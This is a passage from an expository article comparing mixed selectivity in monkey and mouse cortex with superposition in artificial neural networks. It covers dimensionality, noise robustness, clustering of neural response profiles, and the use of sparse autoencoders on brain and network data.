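If the inputs are a and b, no weights will work. Whatever the weights, the totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same number as the totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1), because each pair of cases contains a once and b once. So the first two totals can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. A third input neuron that codes a + b makes no difference, since the readout could already add a and b for itself. But if the third neuron codes the product ab, the readout a + b − 2ab gives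 the right answer every time:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each combination can also be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the three neurons' firing rates. If the third neuron codes a + b, all four points lie on a plane. If it codes ab, they form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate them into any two groups. There are 16 ways to divide four cases between "fire" and "don't fire". A linear readout of a and b can produce 14 of them, and including the product ab allows the other two.

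Rigotti and colleagues used the same idea to measure the dimensionality of the recorded activity. With 24 conditions, there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways to assign each condition to one of two responses. They estimated how many of these assignments a linear readout of the neurons could reproduce on trials not used to train it, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. The prefrontal activity reached 24, the highest possible value. Simulated neurons that had the same amount of noise but each coded only one aspect of the task stayed below 8.

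Fusi and colleagues explain the rule that limits how many dimensions specialized neurons can produce. Together, the neurons that code only one variable with k values contribute at most k − 1 dimensions, and a constant adds one more. The two objects can each take four values and the task can take two, so the limit is 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. Mixing the variables raises the limit to the number of conditions.

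Rigotti's team reached the full 24 dimensions only by adding constructed neurons to the 237 they had recorded, a qualification that Shi and colleagues also mention in their survey. The recorded neurons were too few on their own, and they had not all been recorded at the same time. The team made the additional neurons by relabelling the objects in real recordings, for example by treating a neuron's response to object A as a response to object B. They checked that this did not create dimensions artificially, but the method assumes that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones.

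### When the monkeys made mistakes

A monkey may have no use for a readout that an experimenter can construct, and nobody supposes that its brain needs 16.8 million ways of sorting 24 conditions. High dimensionality is also easy to produce. According to Fusi and colleagues, a layer of nonlinear neurons with random connections is enough, and the largely random inputs to the fly's Kenyon cells may serve this purpose. So the 24 dimensions alone don't show that the mixing is useful.

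The error trials are better evidence. Rigotti and colleagues examined the recall task, which has 12 conditions and in which the monkeys made enough mistakes to analyse. The dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet the program could identify both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. This difference in dimensionality almost disappeared when the team subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but remained when they subtracted the linear part instead. The errors therefore seem to involve a failure to combine the information rather than to store it.

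*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports similar evidence from mice. The mice had to choose a direction based on whether two cues matched, which is the "exactly one" problem again. On trials with identical cues, neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the correct combination when the mouse chose wrongly.

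Both results are correlations. Rigotti and colleagues speculate that influences outside the experimenters' control disrupt the mixing, and they calculate that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such influences than specialized ones. If so, the loss of dimensions could be a side effect of whatever distracted the monkey, and something else could have caused the mistake. Settling this would require disrupting only the nonlinear part of the responses, which is difficult because the same neurons also carry the rest.

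A readout with many dimensions to choose from can learn a rule that fits a few examples but fails on new ones, so more dimensions aren't always better. Fusi and colleagues give the example of judging which ear hears the louder sound, where the brain would do best to keep only the difference between the two ears. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed monkeys from their first session on a task in which a colour and a shape jointly predicted a reward, again by the "exactly one" rule. Across 376 prefrontal neurons, dimensionality fell as the animals learned. A single rule of this kind needs only one combination of colour and shape, so it makes sense that a trained animal would keep fewer dimensions than Rigotti's task seemed to require.

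### Mixing as protection against noise

Mixing may help with reliability as well as flexible decisions. Neurons are noisy, so a decoder may mistake the response to one stimulus for the response to another. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) showed that nonlinear mixing can make such mistakes much rarer.

Suppose the stimuli are red or blue, and square or triangular. A specialized code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, while a mixed code has one for each combination of colour and shape.

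| Stimulus | Specialized code: red, blue, square, triangle | Mixed code: red square, red triangle, blue square, blue triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Red triangle | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

In both codes, replacing the square with a triangle switches one neuron off and another on, so the responses to the two shapes are √2 (about 1.41) apart. But the specialized code has two active neurons and the mixed code only one. Johnston and colleagues measure the energy of a response by adding up the squared firing rates, which gives 2 for the specialized code and 1 for the mixed code. If the mixed code uses the same energy as the specialized code, its active neuron can fire at 1.41 instead of 1. The two responses are then 2 apart, so it takes more noise to turn one into the other.

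In general, if a stimulus has K features and each neuron responds to a particular combination of O of them, the squared distance between the closest responses, divided by the energy, is 2O/K. Here K is 2, so the ratio is 1 for the specialized code and 2 for the mixed one. Because large noise is much rarer than small noise, a modest increase in distance can greatly reduce errors. In many of the cases Johnston and colleagues calculated, the specialized code made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code with the same energy.

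Mixing requires more neurons. For six features with ten values each, the specialized code needs 60 neurons, a code that mixes features in pairs needs 1,500, and a code that mixes all six needs a million. Johnston and colleagues found that mixing is still worthwhile under a wide range of conditions, even after counting the energy needed to keep the extra neurons alive.

Mixing also affects the size of decoding errors. If every combination has its own neuron, all the responses are equally far apart, so a decoder is as likely to mistake a 90-degree line for a 180-degree one as for a 100-degree one. Errors are smaller when mixing is partial or when neurons respond to a range of similar values. Some kinds of mixing make decoding worse. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Orhan and Ma in which neurons combine their responses to two stimuli by a kind of averaging. This made it harder to recover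 either stimulus, and in their simulations it did more harm than halving the neurons' sensitivity.

Johnston and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on the lateral intraparietal area, which is involved in eye movements, to see whether the brain mixes variables when no decision requires it. Monkeys had to sort moving dots into two categories and, on some trials, make an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons, 31 responded to combinations of category and eye movement. This fits the idea that mixing protects against noise, but it also fits the idea that neurons mix variables by default, since Johnston and colleagues note that random connections and ordinary learning rules produce mixing.

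They cite stronger evidence from bats, whose brains track which way the head is turned and how far it is tilted. More neurons respond to combinations of the two angles when a bat is manoeuvring quickly and its brain has little time to average out noise, while more respond to only one angle on long, steady flights. Random wiring alone would not explain why the amount of mixing changes with how the bat is flying.

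### Is this superposition?

The terminology makes mixed selectivity and superposition easy to confuse. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", but it distinguishes both from superposition, which it considers a possible cause. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* treats mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as parallel concepts, and suggests that the two fields study mixed selectivity and superposition together.

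Each of the three small codes below represents two variables and contains a neuron that responds to both. The second and third are the rotated pair and the shared dimension from the toy network.

| What the neurons compute | Variables | Neurons | Dimensions used | Neurons that respond to both variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and ab | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and 0.71(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
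| x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first code is nonlinear mixing, which spreads two variables over three dimensions. The second is a rotation, which neuroscientists would call linear mixed selectivity. Only the third, which packs two variables into one dimension, is superposition. A physiologist who recorded one mixed neuron from each code could not tell which code a neuron came from just by knowing that it responds to both variables.

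Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) write in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that superposition typically produces mixed selectivity but can leave some neurons selective for a single feature, so finding such neurons doesn't rule out superposition. Counting the dimensions of the neural activity doesn't show whether superposition is present either, because the activity of 237 neurons can have at most 237 dimensions, however many features it represents.

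The two ideas also address different problems. Superposition makes up for a shortage of dimensions, while nonlinear mixing is useful even when there are more than enough neurons, as there were for the 24 conditions of Rigotti's task. Superposition also requires sparse variables, and the variables in that task were not sparse, because every trial had a first object, a second object and a task once the monkey had seen both objects.

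### The case for treating them as one

The best argument on the other side depends on counting combinations as features. If "A second, after C, during recall" is itself a feature, then nonlinear mixing represents many features, and their number grows very fast as variables are added. A thousand variables that are each on or off have 499,500 pairs. Johnston and colleagues' code for every combination of six features needed a million neurons, and a seventh feature with ten values would make it ten million. A brain that combines many variables can't give every combination its own neuron, so it must leave most combinations out or let them share neurons.

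The network described earlier, which computes the AND of every pair of inputs, shows what such sharing could look like. Its neurons have what physiologists call nonlinear mixed selectivity, because none of them responds to one input alone. The ANDs are also in what interpretability researchers call superposition, because they outnumber the neurons.

This kind of sharing doesn't require training. Shi and colleagues report a proof that suitable random one-layer networks already make all the pairwise ANDs readable. The typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, so quadrupling the neurons halves it. Fusi and colleagues also propose random nonlinear layers as a general way to produce mixed selectivity. Researchers studying flexible decisions and researchers studying network capacity have therefore arrived at much the same method.

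*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes the relationship more cautiously, calling superposition a subtype of distributed representation, the older idea that a network or a brain represents each thing by a pattern across many neurons. Mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex also fit that older idea. Superposition and this kind of mixing can overlap, as they do in the AND network, without being identical.

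Whether the prefrontal cortex really overlaps its combinations is a separate question that needs direct tests on recordings. Counting combinations as features also raises Olah's difficulty with "car or cat", which is that anyone can define any number of functions of the input. Shi and colleagues warn that a readout can find an AND in random activity even if the rest of the network never uses that AND. A combination should count as a feature only if there is evidence that something downstream depends on it. For the prefrontal cortex, the error trials come closest to providing that evidence.

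### What a laboratory task can count

Showing that a region holds more features than dimensions would require counting the features, which a laboratory task can't do. Fusi and colleagues point out that an experiment can't measure more dimensions than it has conditions, however many neurons it records. Rigotti's task, for example, could not have revealed more than 24 dimensions. The limit can be even lower if some conditions produce responses too similar to tell apart. If a monkey reaches in 27 directions and every three neighbouring directions are indistinguishable, the limit is about nine.

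Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that a neuron that seems to respond to only one variable may respond to several but not have been tested enough to show it. The number of variables a neuron is found to respond to therefore depends partly on how many the experimenter varied. The same neurons are presumably also active outside the laboratory, where a monkey deals with food, rivals, offspring and weather.

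Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on what the experimenter calls a variable. Vaccari and colleagues observe that people tend to call a neuron mixed if it codes a position and a context, but selective if it codes a position, even though a position consists of two coordinates. InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 raised the same problem, since it was mixed when described as a detector of cats and cars but selective when described as a detector of V shapes.

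Interpretability researchers can get around the cap on conditions by running a model on billions of words. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The researchers lack the list of variables that Rigotti's team had from the start. The team could look for the first object, the second object and the task in the mixed responses because it had built them into the experiment.

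## Mouse cortex: specialized regions, mostly unspecialized neurons

Rigotti's team recorded from only one area of the monkey brain, so their results don't show how common mixed neurons are in the rest of the cortex. Neuroscientists have disagreed about this for years, partly because laboratories recorded from different regions in different animals doing different tasks. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a packed and surprisingly vehement workshop on the question at the 2023 Cosyne conference.

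Lorenzo Posani, who helped organize the workshop, then worked on a comparison of many regions in one species doing one task. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024), by Posani, Wang and colleagues, analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded over 153 sessions. Nature published the final paper in July 2026. Its dataset was slightly larger, with more than 14,000 neurons from about 180 sessions, according to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*.

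### Mixed neurons can still form groups

Neurons that each respond to several variables may or may not fall into groups. A population has a categorical code if its neurons form distinct groups whose members respond similarly, and a category-free code if each neuron has its own mixture of responses. In the made-up codes below, each pair of numbers gives one neuron's responses to a picture and a movement.

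| Code | Four neurons | Mixed? | Categorical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | no | yes |
| B | (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, −1) | yes | yes |
| C | (1, 0.2), (0.7, −0.9), (−0.4, 1), (0.1, 0.6) | yes | no |

Code B is almost as good as code A for making a parts list, because two descriptions cover all the neurons. Code C needs a separate description for every neuron.

### From a wheel-turning task to a response profile

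The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members run the same experiment in different laboratories and publish the data. An image appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse gets water if it turns a wheel the right way to bring the image to the centre. The image appears on the left in 80 per cent of trials for one block, then on the right in 80 per cent of trials for another. Some images are faint or invisible, so the mouse can get more water by keeping track of which block it is in.

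Posani and colleagues described each trial with eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, and the movements of the whiskers and tongue. They fitted a model of each neuron's firing over one second, in 10-millisecond steps. The model predicts firing by multiplying each variable by a coefficient that changes during the trial, then adding the eight results.

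Without constraints, this model would need 800 coefficients per neuron, enough to fit a lot of noise. The analysis therefore used reduced-rank regression, which builds every neuron's coefficients from a small set of time courses shared by all the neurons. Adding up each variable's coefficients over time gave each neuron a response profile of eight numbers, one per variable. A neuron with 6 for whisking, −3 for the left block and about 0 for the rest fires more when the whiskers move and less during left blocks.

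On average the model explained 16 per cent of the variation in a neuron's firing, about six percentage points more than a prediction from the average response to each condition. Single-trial firing is very noisy, so this isn't a bad result, but the profiles describe only a modest part of what the neurons were doing. Posani and colleagues left out neurons for which the model barely improved the prediction.

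### Telling groups from a cloud

Each neuron is now a point in an eight-dimensional space, and a categorical code should look like several separate clumps of points. Posani and colleagues used k-means to divide the neurons of each region into groups, then measured how separate the groups were with the silhouette score. If a neuron is at an average distance of 1 from the rest of its group and 4 from the nearest other group, its score is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. A neuron on the border between two groups scores about 0.

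K-means always returns groups, even when the data has none. Given the heights of a thousand women, it would divide them into tall and short, even though the distribution has a single peak. Splitting a long, thin cloud of points in half can even get a fairly good clustering score.

To allow for this, they generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the same average, spread, correlations and number of neurons as the real data. They grouped and scored many such clouds, and counted a region as categorical only if its real score was clearly higher than the artificial ones. In one prefrontal area, for example, k-means found what looked like a group of whisking neurons, but the artificial clouds scored just as well.

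### The result at two scales

Only three regions passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and the forelimb part of the primary touch area. In the other regions, the profiles formed a single cloud, as far as the test could tell. Other researchers had used the wiring between regions to order them from sensory to cognitive, and groups tended to be less distinct towards the cognitive end (correlation −0.63).

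Two findings qualify the usual summary that neurons are specialized in primary sensory areas and unspecialized elsewhere. First, most of the other parts of the primary touch area failed the test. Second, the groups in the visual area depended on the block, whisking and the mouse's choice as well as on contrast, so they were not simple visual detectors and resemble code B more than code A.

When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from neighbouring regions that had shown no groups individually, groups appeared. The pooled score was about seven standard deviations above the artificial clouds for the regions that handle touch and movement, and about five above for a set of regions near the midline. The cortex as a whole was also categorical. More strongly connected regions tended to have more similar average profiles. The revised preprint gives more prominence to the contrast between single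 regions and pooled ones, and its abstract describes the code as categorical across the cortex but rarely within a region.

Pooling also produces a larger sample, which makes the same departure from a bell-shaped cloud easier to detect. Sample size may therefore explain part of the contrast, but other evidence suggests that it does not explain all of it. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the researchers could tell from a neuron's responses alone, with surprising accuracy, which module (a set of related regions) it belonged to. Posani compares this to an electoral map, where districts have clear leanings but the people in each hold a mix of opinions.

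### Shattering dimensionality

Even when neurons don't fall into categories, their combined activity may still be easy to decode. Posani and colleagues measured this with shattering dimensionality, which is the fraction of all possible splits of the conditions into two equal groups that a linear readout can perform.

Suppose a region distinguishes four conditions: the image is on the left or right, and the mouse is whisking or still. They can be split into pairs in three ways: by side, by whisking, or by grouping "left and still" with "right and whisking". The arrangement of the four responses determines how many of these splits a linear readout can make.

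| Arrangement of the four responses | By side | By whisking | Third split | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a line: left still, left whisking, right still, right whisking | yes | no | no | 1/3 |
| At the corners of a square | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| At the corners of a tetrahedron | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The real analysis used 16 conditions, from four variables with two values each. Before counting splits, Posani and colleagues merged any conditions that a linear classifier couldn't tell apart in a given region. This left five conditions in the part of the touch cortex that serves the nose, but all 16 in the secondary motor cortex. Sixteen conditions allow 6,435 equal splits, so they tested a random sample. They counted a split as readable if the classifier got at least 65 per cent of new trials right, where guessing would get 50.

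In almost every region, sensory or cognitive, about 90% or more of the splits were readable. Regions with similar scores can still carry different information, because a region that distinguishes five conditions can score as high as one that distinguishes 16. Random connections could also produce a high score, just as they could produce the 24 dimensions that Rigotti's team found, so the score doesn't show that the mouse uses all these splits.

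An orderly code can also have a high score. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) studied how well readouts of monkey neurons generalize to new conditions. Posani and colleagues cite it as evidence that a population can allow nearly every split and still support generalization.

### Why groups cost dimensions

A second measure, the participation ratio, did differ between regions. It measures how many dimensions the responses occupy, taking into account how evenly they spread over them. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one direction. The ratio rose from sensory to cognitive regions and was lower where neurons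 formed clearer groups.

If neurons form k groups of identical cells, the region has in effect only k neurons, however many cells it contains. Variety within the groups relaxes this limit. For M conditions, k randomly placed groups and a spread of σ within each group, Posani and colleagues derived a maximum participation ratio of

Mk(1 + σ²)² ÷ (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²).

With 16 conditions and four groups of identical neurons, the maximum ratio is about 3.0. With σ = 1, it is about 7.8. The measured ratios rose roughly one for one with the maxima predicted from each region's own values, so regions seem to use most of the dimensions their grouping permits.

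By this measure, sensory regions are fairly low-dimensional, so the phrase "always high-dimensional" in the preprint's title was confusing. The published title uses "highly separable" instead. According to a September 2026 essay in The Transmitter, apparent disagreements about the dimensionality of neural activity probably come from differing definitions. For example, a wire bent into a spiral is one-dimensional in the sense that a single number gives a position along it, but the spiral needs three dimensions of space.

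### Studies that found groups

In 2014, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland described a category-free code in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions based on sights and sounds. They found that selectivity for task features was distributed randomly across the neurons, with no sign of groups.

The main evidence against extending this to the whole cortex comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes involved in evaluating options. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) trained rats on a task that combined judging a stimulus with weighing rewards. The neurons fell into distinct groups, and each group's profile matched a single quantity in a model of the rats' choices, such as the rat's confidence. Neurons that send output to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, carried the overall value, one of these quantities. If this result holds up, these neurons are a cell type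 defined by wiring and with a recognizable function, as in the fly, in a part of the brain where few people expected one.

Onken and colleagues (2019) found groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between offers. The neurons encoded the value of an individual offer, the value of the chosen offer, or the choice itself. The researchers grouped the neurons once without regard to any variable and once by the variable that best explained each neuron's activity, then checked whether the two groupings agreed. According to The Transmitter, a 2021 study in rats also supports the existence of specialized neurons in the frontal cortex.

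In a more recent study, Salimian, Grier and Kaufman recorded nearly 40,000 neurons in the sensorimotor cortex of mice that were reaching for and grasping an object. Response properties changed sharply at the anatomical borders. But the neurons also sorted into four groups with characteristic profiles, and every recorded area contained neurons from all four. So in this case, a neuron's region and its group each provided information that the other didn't.

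### How careful studies can disagree

Some of the disagreement may only reflect differences between regions. The orbitofrontal cortex could be categorical and the parietal cortex category-free, in which case the earlier studies were all correct about the regions they recorded from. Posani and colleagues can do little to settle this, because they tested only regions with at least 50 usable neurons. In the preprint, that left about 20 of the 43 regions, including at most one part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

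The task also affects how much specialization a study can find. A mouse turning a wheel for a fixed reward never has to compare a large reward with a small one, so neurons that specialize in value would have little difference in value to respond to. Posani and colleagues say the major limitation of their study is that the task was simple and the mice had often practised it far more than they needed to. They cite work on artificial networks in which complex tasks required distinct groups of neurons but simple ones did not. Testing mice on several tasks could therefore reveal groups that don't show up in a single task.

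Testing more tasks could also break up groups of neurons that look well defined in one task. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* describes a 2026 experiment in which mice heard two tones and had to report whether they matched. Osako and colleagues found a group of prefrontal neurons that stored the first tone while the mouse waited for the second, and then stored the action the mouse was planning. An experimenter who looked only at the first delay would have called them tone neurons. They are mixed in what they store, but they all have the same function if it is described as working memory.

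The choice of variables can affect the result in less obvious ways too. In the wheel task, the side of the image, the choice, the wheel's movement and the reward usually go together, because trained mice are usually right. A regression has trouble separating the effects of such variables, and its errors could blur two tight groups of neurons into one cloud. The model also adds up separate effects, so it can miss a neuron that responds only to a combination of variables. To guard against this, Posani and colleagues repeated the test on the average responses to the 16 conditions and got similar results. But those conditions did not include the choice or the outcome, the kinds of variable that distinguished the orbitofrontal groups.

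In the clustering method, the silhouette score might be to blame, but the comparison with a bell-shaped cloud probably isn't, since Posani and colleagues modelled it on the one that Hirokawa and colleagues used. The score is an average over all the neurons, so a few specialists barely affect it. If ten neurons out of 200 form a tight group and score 0.9 while the others score 0.2, the average is only 0.235. The method is therefore good at showing that most neurons in a region do not form groups, but much less good at showing that none do. It could also detect groups that don't exist. A region where most neurons respond weakly and a few respond very strongly doesn't match a bell curve, so it could pass the test without containing any groups.

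Older studies may also have exaggerated specialization because of which neurons they recorded and kept. Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, points out in The Transmitter that researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can overlook quieter cells that respond to many things. Stefano Fusi, another co-author, has said that for decades researchers discarded neurons whose responses they could not understand.

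On balance, the evidence suggests that in a simple task, most of the mouse cortical regions with enough neurons to test show no clear groups of neurons. It is still unknown whether frontal regions form groups when the animal has more to weigh up, and one more data set from the same task would not resolve this.

### What a region is still worth

If most cortical neurons are like this, neuroscientists lack one supposed advantage over interpretability researchers, because they cannot expect to find a short label for a neuron they pick from a mouse's prefrontal cortex.

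A mouse neuron's location still helps predict what it responds to, whereas an artificial neuron's number within its layer does not. Anatomists can draw the border of a region without knowing what its neurons respond to, and in the mouse those borders predict something about the responses of the neurons inside them.

Regions can also differ in their effects on behaviour even when they carry the same information. In *Information formatting in neuronal populations predicts differential functional contributions to behavior*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2026) recorded simultaneously from a prefrontal area and an area involved in seeing motion while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Both areas carried the same signals but arranged them differently, and stimulating each one changed the monkeys' choices in a different way. A researcher who listed only the variables each area encodes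 would have missed this difference.

Some regions are a much better guide than others to what their cells do. Almost every responsive cell in the monkey's face patch preferred faces, but Tsao's team had found the patch by looking for that response. Anatomists drew the borders of mouse regions for other reasons. Those regions give a researcher a rough idea of what to test, but the researcher still has to do most of the work on individual neurons.

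The anatomical map helps least in the prefrontal cortex. This was one of the two modules in which pooling the regions produced no groups, so its regions did not differ enough on this task to stand out from one another. A study from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, reported by Nautilus in January 2026, also found that prefrontal function in mice follows firing patterns more than anatomical borders. Researchers who want to understand planning and rule-following therefore have to look for structure in the neural activity itself.

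## Testing brains and networks with the same methods

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have mostly used different methods, so some of the apparent differences between brains and networks may come from the methods. A physiologist who tracks eight variables in a mouse and an engineer who trains an autoencoder on billions of activations could reach different conclusions even about the same system. Some researchers have therefore applied the same method to both brains and networks.

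### Which directions are easiest to read

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, asked whether combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than single neurons. To score neurons in image networks and visual cortex the same way, they took the five pictures that activated each neuron most, used another image network to rate how similar each pair looked, and averaged the ratings. A neuron that responds to dogs would score higher than one that responds to both cats and cars. A combination of neurons corresponds to a direction in activity space, and they could score any direction with the same method, using the five pictures that evoked the most activity along it.

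The ratings were checked against an earlier experiment in which people saw the pictures that activated a neuron most and least, then guessed which of two new pictures would also activate it. The ratings predicted people's choices moderately well in a network's early layers (0.71 at best, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but less well in later layers, so most of the analysis used an early layer with 256 neurons.

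The researchers looked for directions with k-means, the clustering method that Posani and colleagues later used on mouse neurons. Here it grouped pictures that produced similar activity across the whole layer, and the centre of each group gave a direction. These directions scored −0.0159 on average, the best sparse autoencoder scored −0.0188, and single neurons scored lower than both. The units are arbitrary, so the numbers rank the methods but don't show how much easier a direction is to read. The directions also did better when a program took the guessing test in place of people. The gain was largest when the program compared pictures by average colour and smallest when it compared them by category.

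The same analysis gave similar results in brains. In recordings from 449 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, which contains the face patches, the gain over single sites was at least as large as in the network. The gain also appeared among 159 neurons from one face patch. Higgins and colleagues had reported in 2021 that single neurons in that patch matched the factors a network had found in pictures of faces, which might describe, for example, a face's shape. Klindt and colleagues found that combinations of neurons matched these factors even better.

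Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition, but their results can be explained without it. The main comparison used 256 directions for 256 neurons, and 128 directions scored about as well. The readable directions therefore did not have to outnumber the neurons, and features along rotated axes could have given the same result. The comparison may also favour the groups. Pictures near the centre of a group produce similar activity in all 256 neurons, whereas a neuron's top five pictures need only strongly activate that one neuron, so the group's pictures should look more alike. This could explain why the groups also scored better than single neurons in untrained networks, which have not learned any features.

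In another test, which did not use k-means, they added the activity of two neurons at a time and scored how easy the sum was to interpret. Most sums were harder to interpret than the better of the two neurons, but a sizable fraction were easier, in both the network and the monkeys. However, 256 neurons form 32,640 pairs, so some would improve by chance.

### Sparse autoencoders fitted to brain scans

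*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to fMRI scans of eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. It treated each visual region separately and compared the autoencoder's patterns of activity with single voxels and with older ways of dividing the data.

To find out what a pattern responds to, the researchers took the photographs that activated it most. AI models had already labelled every photograph using a list of about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth". A concept counted as found if it applied to roughly half or more of at least one pattern's top photographs, with an allowance for rare concepts. The researchers then added responses that a network had predicted for another 120,000 photographs and repeated the analysis.

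| Method | Concepts found, scans only | Concepts found, with predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal component analysis | 20 | 78 |
| Independent component analysis | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

With scans alone, the autoencoder found more than twice as many concepts as single voxels did, so sparse directions are useful for reading brain scans too. But this isn't evidence that the regions hold more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that conventional independent component analysis can return at most one component per dimension. With enough data, it still found nearly as many concepts as the autoencoder, which has no such limit. The gap was clearer under a stricter criterion, where the autoencoder found 51 concepts and independent component analysis found 34.

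Some of the extra readable structure in the predicted responses could come from the network that predicted them. Wasserman and colleagues guarded against this by checking their explanations on real scans they had not used to choose those explanations.

In a region that responds to bodies, 61 per cent of the concepts appeared in all eight people, significantly more than chance. In the fusiform face area, 42 per cent did, also above chance. Any two people shared 73 per cent of the concepts there, but this was not significantly more than chance, because lists of common concepts overlap a good deal anyway.

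Researchers have applied these methods less often to recordings of individual neurons. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. The resulting features are features of the transformer. They may be good hypotheses about the mouse, but a model can accurately predict the activity of neurons without computing things the way the neurons do.

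### The same features in different mixtures

Researchers also compare systems directly, by showing them the same pictures and measuring how similar their activity is. Superposition can make this misleading.

Suppose two image networks both distinguish cats, cars, trees and books. Each has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, so each neuron represents two of the four categories with opposite signs, as the toy network did with two features in one dimension. Network A pairs cats with cars and trees with books, while network B pairs cats with trees and cars with books.

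| Picture | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Book | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Anyone who knows the scheme can tell from either network what the picture shows, so the two networks hold the same four features. But the usual measures disagree:

- Matching each neuron in A with its best partner in B gives correlations of only 0.5.
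- Linear regression, which predicts each neuron in B from a weighted sum of both neurons in A, explains half the variance.
- Representational similarity analysis compares which pictures each network treats as alike. Network A gives cats and cars opposite activity and cats and trees unrelated activity, while B does the reverse. Across the six pairs of pictures, the two networks' similarities have a correlation of −0.5.

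The disagreement disappears if one first separates the features. Applying a ReLU to each neuron's activity and to its negative gives the same four numbers for both networks, one per feature, though in a different order. Every measure then gives a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues calculated how similar two networks appear when each mixes the same n features at random into m neurons. Two standard measures, including representational similarity analysis, give a score of about m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the score is about 0.09, which most researchers would take to mean that the networks have almost nothing in common. Yet 100 neurons can be enough to recover all the features if only ten are active at a time, because the number needed is on the order of 10 × ln(1,000/10), or about 46.

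Similarity scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations, pairs that shared only some of their features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the networks with identical features had packed them into fewer neurons.

Liu and colleagues derive this result mathematically, so it holds for any networks that meet their assumptions. One assumption is that the two networks mix their features independently. Two networks with the same design and training data may mix them in similar ways, in which case the scores would fall less. A low score also can't show that a particular pair of real networks is in superposition, because networks with truly different features would score low too.

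### Separating the features before comparing

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested whether separating features makes trained networks look more similar. They began with toy networks that stored up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, training each size twice from different random starts. Even for features that both versions had learned, almost every neuron's mixture of features had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other version. Replacing the neurons with sparse autoencoder latents raised the similarity scores for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered them for those with 8, where the two versions had fewer features in common.

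Results from real image networks were more mixed. When Longon and colleagues matched units one to one, autoencoder latents improved the match at both depths they tested in a vision transformer. In ResNet50, an older kind of image network, latents improved the match in a late layer but worsened it in a middle one. With linear regression, one network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But using latents to predict the other network's latents usually lowered the score, probably because the two autoencoders' errors add up.

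They then used the networks to predict fMRI responses in people's visual cortex. In one person, using latents instead of neurons improved the predictions by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer. Results were similar in three other people. The autoencoders had never received brain data, so at least some of what they extract from a network also helps to describe the brain.

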